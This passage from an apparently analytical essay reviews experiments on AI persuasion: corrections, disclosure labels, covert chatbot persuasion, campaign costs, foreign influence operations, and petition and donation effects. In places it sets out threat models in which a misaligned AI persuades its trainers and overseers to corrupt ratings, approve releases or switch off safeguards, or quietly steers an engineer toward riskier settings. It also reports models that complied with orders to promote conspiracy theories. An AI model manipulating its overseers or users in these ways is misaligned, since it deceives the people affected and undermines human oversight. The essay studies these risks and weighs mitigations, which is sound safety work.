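Few opponents will get to reply under such good conditions. The correction came immediately, addressed the exact claims each person had just heard, and included an admission that the first AI had lied. A rival campaign would have to find the same person, guess what the AI had told them and persuade them to listen, with no admission from the other side. The participants had also been unsure about the theory from the start, so they had little attachment to it. A new belief may be harder to change once someone has held it for a month and told their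 friends about it.

Developers can also restrict the arguments a model uses to persuade. In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief in conspiracies by just 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11 points. In some conversations, the model looked for accurate evidence and ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. The remaining increase in belief is consistent with David Rand's earlier point that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

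Someone who wants to deceive people will not add that instruction, so safeguards would have to come with the model. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 followed the order to promote a conspiracy in only 21% of conversations, and on average it lowered belief by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied at least 88% of the time and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Newer models have replaced all four. The gap between GPT-5.2 and the other three suggests that a capable model can refuse to mislead people, but that developers have to aim for this.

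In the same experiment, what people believed differed from what they would say in public. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. The share of people who would post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points when the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for a theory, that share rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A campaign of false claims may therefore persuade people who don't pass the message on. That would slow its spread, but those people can still vote based on their new beliefs.

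### Warnings, labels and disclosure

A correction comes after the damage, whereas a warning can reach people first. Researchers have tested several kinds.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a persuasive chatbot about issues from the Levers study. One group saw no notice, a second saw a prominent label marking the content as AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave Americans a short paragraph explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. The strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment said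 that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party the participant opposed, and came with a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, beside a politician from that party.

| What people learned before the conversation | Change in AI's persuasive effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| They are talking with an AI | None detectable (12.6 points without the label, 13.1 with it) | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
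| This AI is biased against their party | 28% smaller | DiGiuseppe and Robison |
| People can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate | 48% smaller | Orchinik and Rand |
| This AI's goal and instructions | About 50% smaller (6.3 points) | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

The label failed because participants already knew they were talking with an AI. At least 98% in every group realised this, and 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered one. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to tell users when they are talking with an AI. That rule may help people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, as readers of r/changemyview did, but it doesn't seem to protect people who already know they are talking with an AI.

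Participants warned about bias or purpose wrote more and argued back more in both experiments that looked at this, so the smaller effect was not due to people giving up on the conversation. Outside a study, many would probably close the window, which would reduce the effect on them further. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also found that people who saw the instructions wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

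Disclosure worked less well in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a "Sponsored" label and a notice that the chatbot would promote some products only slightly reduced the share of people who chose a promoted product, to 55.5%. Perhaps people expect a shop to recommend its own goods and don't much mind because a wrong choice costs them little.

The general warning is the most relevant one for an AI with its own aims. Telling users a chatbot's goal only works if its operator knows the goal and reports it honestly. Someone running a covert campaign wouldn't report it, and the operator of a misaligned system might not know it. Orchinik and Rand found no significant difference between the general warning and a version that also revealed which way the AI would argue. If that result holds up, schools or employers could protect people without knowing anything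 about the persuader. But the evidence that the two warnings work equally well is fairly weak, because the estimates for both were imprecise.

Full disclosure left half of the effect, which is still substantial. The remaining 6.3 points are close to the 6.9 that professional canvassers achieved in the contest with experts, although the issues and participants differed. Participants also saw each warning minutes before the conversation. People may stop noticing a warning that appears every day, as they have with cookie banners, and these experiments didn't test for that.

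Warnings can also protect false beliefs. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT defended the consensus among economists against popular misconceptions. Without a warning, 34% of people completely reversed their view, but only 22% did so after the strongest warning. A government or company that wanted to keep people misinformed could use the same tactic by accusing honest AI systems of bias. The general warning may be safer, since it did not significantly lower people's overall trust in AI, but Orchinik and Rand tested it on contested political questions rather than matters of fact.

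### Which paths need a lasting change

A change in mass opinion only has to last until people vote, so persuading them in the last few days probably avoids much of the fading and leaves rivals little time to reply. Postal voting makes this easier, because a chatbot could talk with someone with the ballot paper in front of them. Holding on to power is harder, because opponents have years to publish warnings and corrections before the next election.

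A **decision-maker** can need to stay persuaded for only a few minutes if nobody can undo the decision, as in the Arup fraud. A minister who backs a bill has to stay convinced through months of debate. If the minister's attitude faded at the rate seen among survey participants, more than half of the shift would be gone after the first month. Officials may not behave like survey participants, but a delay also gives advisers time to find the false claims.

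Recruiting someone for a single errand, such as handing over a password, doesn't require a lasting change in their attitudes. Someone who works for an AI system for years must keep believing in the cause or have another reason to stay, such as pay or fear of exposure. The system could also keep talking to them to maintain their belief.

A brief change in the attitudes of **trainers and overseers** is enough to corrupt a single rating or win a single approval. Keeping a safeguard switched off for months requires a lasting change or repeated persuasion, and gives colleagues more chances to notice. Requiring a second approval a few weeks after the first, from someone who has not talked with the system in the meantime, would give the effect of persuasion time to fade. This would not help with steps that take effect immediately, such as giving the system internet access.

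## Checking whether persuasion happens outside paid studies

Warnings and corrections matter only once someone has started listening to a persuader. Almost everyone in the experiments listened, because researchers paid them to take part. Outside the experiments, few people choose to talk about politics with a campaign's chatbot, and a chatbot that argued covertly for eight weeks barely changed its users' views. So far, AI's influence on mass opinion seems limited more by how little attention people give it than by how well it argues. A company whose assistant people already use every day has much less trouble getting their attention.

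### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. The share of a population that is persuaded is roughly the share that receives the message multiplied by the share of those recipients who accept it. If only one in 100 people contacted by a campaign is willing to have a conversation, and 10 in 100 of those who have it are persuaded, the campaign persuades one person for every 1,000 it contacts.

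In paid experiments, nearly 100% of participants complete the first step, exposure to the chatbot, because they have agreed to take part and the survey puts it in front of them. This is a sensible way to measure acceptance, but it leaves out the step on which campaigns spend much of their money. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and getting someone's attention the difficult one.

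People may also refuse to listen because they object to AI outreach itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most studies make participants engage with the AI's message and don't measure whether people consider such outreach legitimate. A voter who finds it illegitimate may delete the message or think less of the candidate who sent it. An experiment that requires everyone to have the conversation can't capture either reaction.

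### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence on what happens when exposure isn't enforced is a field experiment that Kalla released in November 2026. The experiment, whose analysis plan was registered in advance, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

- **Covert persuasion:** for eight weeks, participants had a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. It did not reveal that it was doing this.
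- **No persuasion:** participants had the same kind of chatbot without the modification.
- **Overt persuasion:** participants had the unmodified chatbot, followed by one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

The single overt conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times the 0.034 shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 21 percentage points for the overt conversation and 1 point for covert persuasion.

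The 21 points are close to the 20 that Chen and colleagues measured on immigration in their 2026 comparison with campaign advertisements. Kalla's participants were therefore about as easy to persuade as people in ordinary survey experiments, so stubbornness can't explain why the covert chatbot did so badly.

The covert effect might be zero. If the three groups were about equal in size, chance alone would typically move such an estimate by 0.03 to 0.04 SD. By the same reasoning, the true effect is unlikely to be much above 0.1 SD, which is less than a third of the overt effect.

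Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. That seems right for ordinary chatbot use, but the averages are consistent with two explanations. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, and the covert arguments moved those users as much as an overt conversation would have, the average effect would be 0.036 SD, almost exactly what Kalla found. The average would also be tiny if the policy came up often but users ignored what the chatbot said about it.

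The difference matters to anyone who wants to use such a chatbot to persuade people. If the chatbot had few chances to raise the topic, an operator could tell it to steer conversations there, but that would achieve little if users dismissed its arguments.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports an experiment in which every conversation gave the chatbot an opportunity to persuade, because participants were choosing an e-book. When the chatbot was free to persuade covertly, 61.2% of participants picked a sponsored book, far more than when sponsored books only appeared among the options. However, these participants had little reason to prefer one unfamiliar book to another, and they wanted a recommendation, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for help with a tax form has not asked for its opinion of tax policy.

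Kalla's chatbot also had a narrower task than a real manipulator would have. It argued about one policy, while an operator with wider aims could pursue dozens and pick whichever one a user was likely to bring up. It always argued against the user's view, although hardening an existing view or getting a supporter to vote may be easier. It also didn't choose whom to talk to, whereas *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI could target a person's close allies, constituents and social media as well as the person. Covert persuasion could therefore have a larger effect than 0.034 SD, but none of this shows that a better-designed campaign would work.

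The comparison also somewhat favors overt persuasion, because the single overt conversation came last and its effect had little time to fade. If 40% of the effect remained after a month, as in the Levers study, it would be about 0.14 SD, still four times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion.

### What it costs to persuade one person

A campaign can use ads or payments to get people into an overt conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tests both and estimates the cost of each lasting change of opinion. Simon gives the published result as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for standard campaigning. An earlier draft sets out the calculation, with a top figure of $74.

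A survey experiment with 5,198 people measured support for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. A conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points of that increase remained in both groups.

The researchers assumed that these 5 points would carry over to the real world in full for the chatbot but not for the video, because people online pay less attention to an advertisement than survey participants do. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, which reduces the 5 points to 0.05.

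| Way of reaching people | Cost of one contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid participants on the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

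The last figure in each row is the cost of a contact divided by the chance that it persuades someone. Conversations on Prolific cost $2.39 each and persuade 5 people in 100, so each persuaded person costs $2.39 ÷ 0.05, or about $48. Running the AI cost only about five cents per conversation, and nearly all the money went on finding people willing to talk.

AI's cost advantage depends almost entirely on the 1% figure. With the experts' median of 14%, the advertisement would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded person, far less than any of the chatbot methods. AI is cheaper only if an advertisement keeps less than about 2% of the effect it has in a survey. That is possible. Field experiments usually find very small effects from campaign contact, which is why the researchers chose the lowest figure. But they applied no discount to the chatbot, even though people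 who came through Meta were less willing to engage with it than the Prolific participants.

AI compares better with newer models, but they don't settle the question. The chatbots in the 2025 paper were about as persuasive as the videos, while those in the 2026 comparison were roughly 1.4 to 2.3 times as persuasive. Doubling the chatbot's effect would halve its cost to between $24 and $37, which is still several times the $7.

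"Persuaded voter" also overstates the result, because the 5 points measure support for a tuition policy. In the American election experiment, 100 conversations gained about 2 votes, and perhaps a third of the effect lasted a month. At $3.68 per conversation, that would be roughly $550 for each gained vote that lasted a month.

Press coverage has claimed, based on the same paper, that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Chen and colleagues showed 8,253 people the advertisement offering $1. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. These counts measure the response to an online advertisement, which most people scroll past whatever it offers, so more would probably have agreed if someone had asked all 8,253 directly.

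Still, an engagement rate of about 0.9% is a fair estimate for a campaign that has to recruit people by advertising, though it may be too high. The advertisement came from a university, which people tend to trust more than a campaign, and it offered money. Without the payment, each dollar of advertising produced only about a quarter as many conversations.

### Texting voters in the 2026 midterms

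In the 2026 midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns also used AI to text voters directly. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, a campaign loads a language model with approved material and instructs it how to engage voters. The model can then hold thousands of conversations a day, record what each voter cares about and, in some cases, try to change the voter's mind. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who used the software in his run for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted more voters to feel that the campaign had listened to them.

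People in the texting industry disagree about whether AI helps campaign texting. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some expect AI to transform campaigning because it can answer questions and collect voters' concerns. Others consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

The few published results support the sceptics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign that reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. So 0.17% to 0.34% of targeted voters had a conversation that long. Conversations about as long as the 14-minute ones in the contest with expert humans were probably more common, so the share of targeted voters who had one is between 0.2% and 1.7%.

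These engagement rates don't show whether anyone changed their vote. People who text with a candidate's chatbot for an hour may already support the candidate or enjoy arguing with a machine. To measure persuasion, a campaign would have to text a randomly chosen half of its list and later survey both halves.

### How many people a campaign could move

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of the effect on a whole electorate:

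people reached × share who engage × effect × retention = people who stay persuaded

The table applies this to the earlier example of a 51 to 49 race with 30 million voters, where about 300,000 switched votes would change the result.

| | Low | High | Where the values come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 10 million | 30 million | A third of the electorate, or all of it |
| Share who engage | 0.17% | 1.7% | Voters who texted for an hour, or who replied at all |
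| Votes gained per 100 conversations | 2 | 10 | The American experiment, or opponents in Canada and Poland |
| Retention | 25% | 100% | A month before the vote, or the same day |
| **Votes gained** | **85** | **51,000** | |

Even the high estimate, which is deliberately generous, is only about a sixth of what the campaign needs. It assumes that the campaign contacts every voter just before they vote and that everyone who sends a single reply has a full conversation. If every gained vote came from the rival, 51,000 votes would decide a race with a margin below about a third of a percentage point. Some elections are that close, but a campaign can't count on being in one.

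Chen and colleagues made a similar estimate for the United States. If the paid advertisement reached 130 million adults, about half the country's total, they would expect 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and 57,000 persuaded people. The persuaded share of the people reached falls between the low and high estimates.

The high estimate is 600 times the low one, and the share of voters who engage contributes more to that range than any other factor. Doubling a model's persuasiveness would double the votes gained, while getting 17% of voters to talk instead of 1.7% would multiply them by ten.

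A company that runs a popular assistant would start from a much higher rate, because its users come to it. Suppose half of the 30 million voters use the same assistant, and its owner covertly instructs it to argue for a policy. The 1-point effect that Kalla measured already accounts for how rarely the policy comes up, so we can multiply it directly by the number of users: 15 million users × 1 percentage point = 150,000 people who change sides. That is three times the high estimate for a texting campaign, at almost no cost per person, and the persuasion could continue until polling day.

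This figure is very uncertain. The true effect may be zero, and people change their opinions about a policy more easily than their votes for a well-known candidate. The company would also have to hide the instruction from its own staff and from outsiders who tested the assistant for bias. Even so, a weak effect could matter if one actor controlled what a large part of the electorate heard every day. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will have little effect on public opinion in general, but makes a partial exception for governments that control AI development and could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

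### Covert influence operations

Foreign governments have had access to the same models as campaigns, and fewer scruples about using them. The main public record of their use is a series of reports in which OpenAI describes the activity of the ChatGPT accounts it banned.

The early operations mostly failed to find an audience. OpenAI's first report, from 2024, covered five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2 and that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

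Three reports from 2026 give a more varied picture.

In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising household electricity prices. Americans were already arguing about this, so even if opinion shifted, nobody could easily tell how much the operation had contributed.

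In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank, supposedly based in Israel. Its website carried copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operation was elaborate but seems to have reached relatively small audiences.

OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers an Iranian operation that planted articles under invented journalists' names and a Russian one, "Dark Clark", that ran a sham research centre in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level.

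The Russian case shows that an operation using AI can spread widely, but AI does not seem to have done much of the persuading. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content. They did use it to create fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

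This resembles an ordinary propaganda operation with lower administrative costs. It fits another prediction in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, that AI will help less capable actors most by making it easier to produce material and monitor opponents. The operators may also have invented some of their success. They claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but people who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate.

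OpenAI can only report the operations it catches on its own systems. Its reports would leave out an operator who runs an open model on private computers, or one who uses ChatGPT carefully enough to escape notice. The scale also measures how far material spreads, which is closer to whether people receive a message than whether they accept it, so even a Category 5 rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

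### What the missing effects show

Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can now use AI that out-argues experts, so if the experiments were a good guide to real influence, we should see that influence somewhere, and we don't. Tadepalli's explanation is that the experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Their participants volunteer their attention, hold their views loosely and trust the AI by default, while a real canvasser has to get people's attention before they close the door.

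Simon also expects attention to limit AI's influence for the foreseeable future. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, goes further and lowers the estimate of AI's persuasive ability. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places AI somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional. This estimate uses a broad definition of persuasion that includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what whole groups take for granted, none of which the contests with humans tested.

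The conclusion about attention is well supported, but some of Tadepalli's evidence is weak. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans, who spent about 90% of it, lost badly. But making an advertisement with AI is very different from having AI hold a conversation, and parties lose elections for many other reasons.

Tadepalli also argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards Republicans that polls would partly miss. Polls instead underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. That is evidence against a Republican swing of several points, but it can't rule out smaller effects. Even the high estimate for a texting campaign is 51,000 votes out of 30 million, or 0.17%, and a four-point polling error would hide an effect 20 times that size.

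The evidence on foreign operations was also out of date. Tadepalli's November 2026 post relied on OpenAI's 2024 report, even though OpenAI had described the Category 5 operation five weeks before the post appeared. Finally, Tadepalli asks whether readers ever see AI persuasion working online. But users of r/changemyview never voiced suspicion of the AI's comments, so readers' failure to notice AI persuasion is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

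The difficulty of detecting effects is therefore a good objection to the evidence from elections, but a weak one to Kalla's experiment, which had a control group and could easily have detected an effect as large as that of an overt conversation. It found almost no effect from covert persuasion. Anyone who thinks AI is already changing many minds unnoticed has to explain why it didn't do so in this experiment.

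**Slow adoption** is a better explanation for the midterms. The models that clearly beat advertisements are recent, so 2026 may have been the first American national election in which a campaign could have expected a chatbot to work better than a video. Campaigns were still experimenting, and the 2028 elections will be a fairer test. But slow adoption doesn't seem to be the only obstacle, because one campaign that did use AI got replies from fewer than 2% of the voters it targeted.

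**Refusals built into public models** explain the least. They can block some false claims, as GPT-5.2's did in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, but most of the leading models in that test complied. Ordinary campaigning also doesn't require a model to lie. The midterm chatbots answered voters' questions as instructed, and Kalla's custom chatbot was designed for covert persuasion. An operator whose model refuses can switch to an open one.

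Experiments may also underestimate what AI could do if someone used it without ethical limits. Linch points out that raters in an OpenAI test put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones, whereas the AI in the Reddit experiment, which lied freely about who it was, reportedly ranked at the 98th. This comparison is shaky because the Reddit ranking is probably too high, and the OpenAI test measured how persuasive arguments looked to raters, which rarely matches how persuasive they are. The general point is still reasonable, because researchers can't ethically spend months befriending people to deceive them.

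The missing effects are therefore good evidence that AI was not shifting elections by several points in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about how persuasive AI is to the people who talk to it, because a highly persuasive AI that hardly anyone talks to would produce the same result as an unpersuasive one. A forecast about mass opinion should depend mainly on whether exposure grows, for instance if people start asking their everyday assistant how to vote.

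The other paths to power require far fewer listeners. A 1.7% reply rate is far too low for a campaign that needs 300,000 votes, but a recruiter who contacts a million people would get 17,000 replies and may need only a few. A legislator's office has to read at least some of what people send it. Staff who train or oversee an AI system read its output as part of their job, so their exposure rate is already close to that of a paid experiment, where it is nearly 100%.

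## Checking whether persuasion leads to costly action

An AI system gains nothing from persuading people unless they act. An overseer has to approve a release or switch off a safeguard, for example, or a recruit has to run an errand. Experiments show that AI can get people to sign petitions and give away small sums, but they don't show whether it can get people to risk a job or break the law. The arguments that change the most minds also don't seem to be the ones that lead to the most action.

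### The self-interest objection

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that persuasion tests don't measure whether people will act against their own interests, which they consider the most important question. Their example is a set of tests by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, published in 2024. In some, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others carried a small cost, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity without any AI urging them to. The DeepMind researchers had warned that their tests were unrealistic and not a "social science experiment", but Narayanan and Kapoor object that readers still treat the results as evidence about safety.

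They also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They think humans are already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, and that AI's advantage in speed matters in chess but in few other areas. The contest with expert humans undermined part of this reasoning, because AI's lead over the debaters came from writing faster. But people give up nothing by changing a rating, so the debates did not test the prediction.

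A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that events are already proving the prediction wrong. It cites the debates between GPT-4 and human participants, in which people again gave up nothing by changing their minds. It also cites reports that link chatbots to the deaths of several users and to a plot to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The people in these reports did lose or risk a great deal. But they may already have been in danger or had a plan, and without a comparison group we can't tell how much the chatbots contributed. Such cases are weak evidence of how AI affects most people. They are more relevant to recruitment, where a few unusual people may be enough.

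The objection is also weaker when a manipulator can hide an action's downsides. The Arup employee who sent $25 million to criminals thought the payment was part of the job. An overseer who approves a dangerous system because of a false safety argument would likewise think they were doing their job. Most of the experiments test only the ability to get people to accept downsides they can see, which is different from the ability to keep people from noticing them.

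### Petitions, donations and clicks

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports the largest test of AI's effect on political behaviour. The researchers ran two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, with 14,779 British adults in total. In each, an AI talked with participants for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform or the treatment of pigs. It had instructions not to reveal this aim. The control group talked with an AI about a non-political topic, such as recycling.

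The researchers counted participants as having signed a petition only if they entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and submitted the form. AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the 2025 experiment and by 19.7 points in the 2026 one, which used newer models and different strategies. The researchers also reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that these effects were as large as those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often larger, although the experiments differed widely.

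In 2025, participants could also help the organisation in ways that took money or effort. They could give it part of a bonus of between £0.50 and £4, and AI raised the average gift by 8p, or 4.9% of the bonus. They could also click on the screen up to 100 times, earning the organisation 3p per click. AI added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty. Together, the two effects were worth only about 15p per person, although the conversations made people much more likely to sign.

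The effect persisted with larger bonuses, though. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, AI raised the average gift by 12p. If equal numbers received each amount, that is 4% of the average bonus, close to the 4.9% for all participants. This is weak evidence that people still respond when somewhat more is at stake, but £4 just received from a researcher is very different from a month's wages.

### Raising money against professional fundraisers

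AI had a larger effect on giving when the cause was a famous charity. In the last of their studies comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 talked with one of 18 professional canvassers, and 341 had a non-political conversation. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

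Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points, or about 7p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, but the bigger difference was that Claude's donors gave about 13p more.

AI's advantage therefore extends from changing attitudes to getting people to give money. Its effect on giving was more than three times that of the canvassers, whereas its effect on attitudes was a little under twice theirs. But this was an easy kind of giving, and as Narayanan and Kapoor say of the DeepMind tests, people often donate willingly. AppcoUK's work for Save the Children had brought in £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each, so its canvassers normally ask for far more than £1 and may be better at getting larger donations. They were also working by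 text chat. Claude's effect was no longer detectable at the follow-up months later.

It is unclear why AI raised 21p here and only 8p for the political organisations. It may have helped that Save the Children is well known and that the model was newer. The researchers had also told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve instead of arguing that the cause was important. They did not compare this approach with any other, so they can't say how much it contributed.

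### Investments, supplements and books

A persuader can change what people prefer without changing what they will pay for. After each conversation, Akbulut and colleagues presented offers that participants believed were real, although the charities, investments and health supplements were invented. The control group read one-sided cards instead of talking with Gemini 3 Pro. The percentages in the table come from the study's published counts.

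| Action | One-sided cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree to sign a petition anonymously | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donate part of a bonus to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Ask to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Stake a small bonus on the chosen investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Ask to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Give up part of a bonus to try a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

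Only the increases in petition signing and investment were statistically significant. The increase in donations, of about 2.5 percentage points, may be real but is small.

The gap between preference and purchase was clearest in the health results. Among people who initially preferred the other supplement, 55% switched after talking with the manipulative AI, compared with 46% of those who read the cards. But people who talked with the AI were hardly more likely than those who read the cards to give up money to try a supplement. With about 1,050 people in each group, an effect on purchases of more than about four percentage points is unlikely.

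The investment result is less worrying than it looks, because investing was not a sacrifice. Participants believed they could double their stake or lose half of it, so anyone convinced by the AI's argument had a selfish reason to invest. Manipulative tactics also made no significant difference to any of the six actions. None of the tactics the researchers analysed was associated with more action, though some were associated with changes in belief.

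*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* found a similar gap in online shopping. Nearly three times as many people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted the sponsored books as when an ordinary search page listed them near the top. The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept their book, with no significant difference between the chatbot and the search page. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everyone took the cash.

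The researchers reasonably interpret this as a sign of real conviction, because people whom the chatbot had persuaded stood by their choice as often as anyone else. But they had also predicted that talking with a chatbot would make people keep their book more often. The chatbot strongly influenced which book people chose, but it had no detectable effect on whether they would give up a dollar to keep it.

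This experiment also comes closest to testing whether AI can persuade people to accept harms they don't notice. Only 22% of the people who talked with the promoting chatbot noticed any bias. When the researchers told it to hide its intentions, 15% noticed, and 40.7% still chose a sponsored book. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so following the advice did people little harm. But a seller could use the same method to promote a worse product to buyers who didn't know it was worse, and a misaligned assistant could use it to recommend a riskier setting to an engineer who saw no reason to prefer the safer one.

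### Debts, and where the evidence stops

The best field evidence on a costlier act comes from debt collection, where human callers did better than AI. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese lender that each month randomly assigned some overdue loans to AI callers for the first five days and others to humans. By the fifth day, the AI callers had collected less than the humans, with a gap equal to 12% of the overdue balance. On the first call borrowers answered, the share who promised to repay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word.

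Human callers took over the AI's cases on the sixth day and soon recovered most of the difference. But people the AI had called first were still 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each monthly payment over the next year.

These callers are outdated. The lender was using them in 2021, before ChatGPT, and several upgrades during the study were still improving how well they understood speech. A current model would hold a much better conversation. The result about promises may still apply to newer models, because Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine than to a person. If so, a recruit who agrees to do something for an AI may be less likely to do it than one who agrees to do it for a person. The petition experiments can't settle this, because participants could sign within minutes of saying that they would.

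The table ranks the tested actions roughly by how much people give up to take them. The effects come from different studies with different control groups, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Action | Cost to the person | AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a policy | None | About 13 points out of 100 |
| Choose a sponsored book | None that the person can see | 61% chose one, compared with 22% using search |
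| Sign a petition | Name, email address and unwanted emails | 13 to 20 percentage points more people |
| Click to raise money | Up to 100 clicks | About 2 more clicks |
| Stake a bonus on an investment | A possible loss of about 50 cents | 8 to 10 percentage points more people |
| Donate to a political organisation | Part of a £0.50 to £4 bonus | 8p more |
| Donate to a famous charity | Part of a £1 bonus | 21p more |
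| Keep a chosen book | $1 in cash | None detectable |
| Repay an overdue loan | A loan payment | Older AI callers did worse than humans |
| Break a workplace rule, leak a secret or commit a crime | Job, reputation or freedom | Not tested |

Controlled studies of current models have only tested decisions involving a few pounds, partly because, as Akbulut and colleagues point out, researchers can't justify causing participants real harm. Frauds such as the one at Arup show that people take very costly actions when criminals use AI to deceive them. But total fraud losses wouldn't show how much of the harm came from an AI's skill at persuasion, because criminals also use fake voices, stolen data and large numbers of attempts.

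Researchers could test some more serious acts without harming anyone. For example, they could hire people for a realistic office task with a clear confidentiality rule, then have an AI ask for an invented "secret". Breaking the rule would feel like a breach of duty, but nobody would lose a job or expose real information. Researchers would still learn little about whether an AI could persuade someone to risk prison, but breaking a confidentiality rule is much closer than donating to what an AI needs from an overseer.

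### Why changing minds and producing action can differ

The petition experiments also tested whether persuasion methods that changed support for the petition more also increased signing more. In 2025, the researchers compared all 15 combinations of five AI models and three kinds of instruction, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In 2026, they compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

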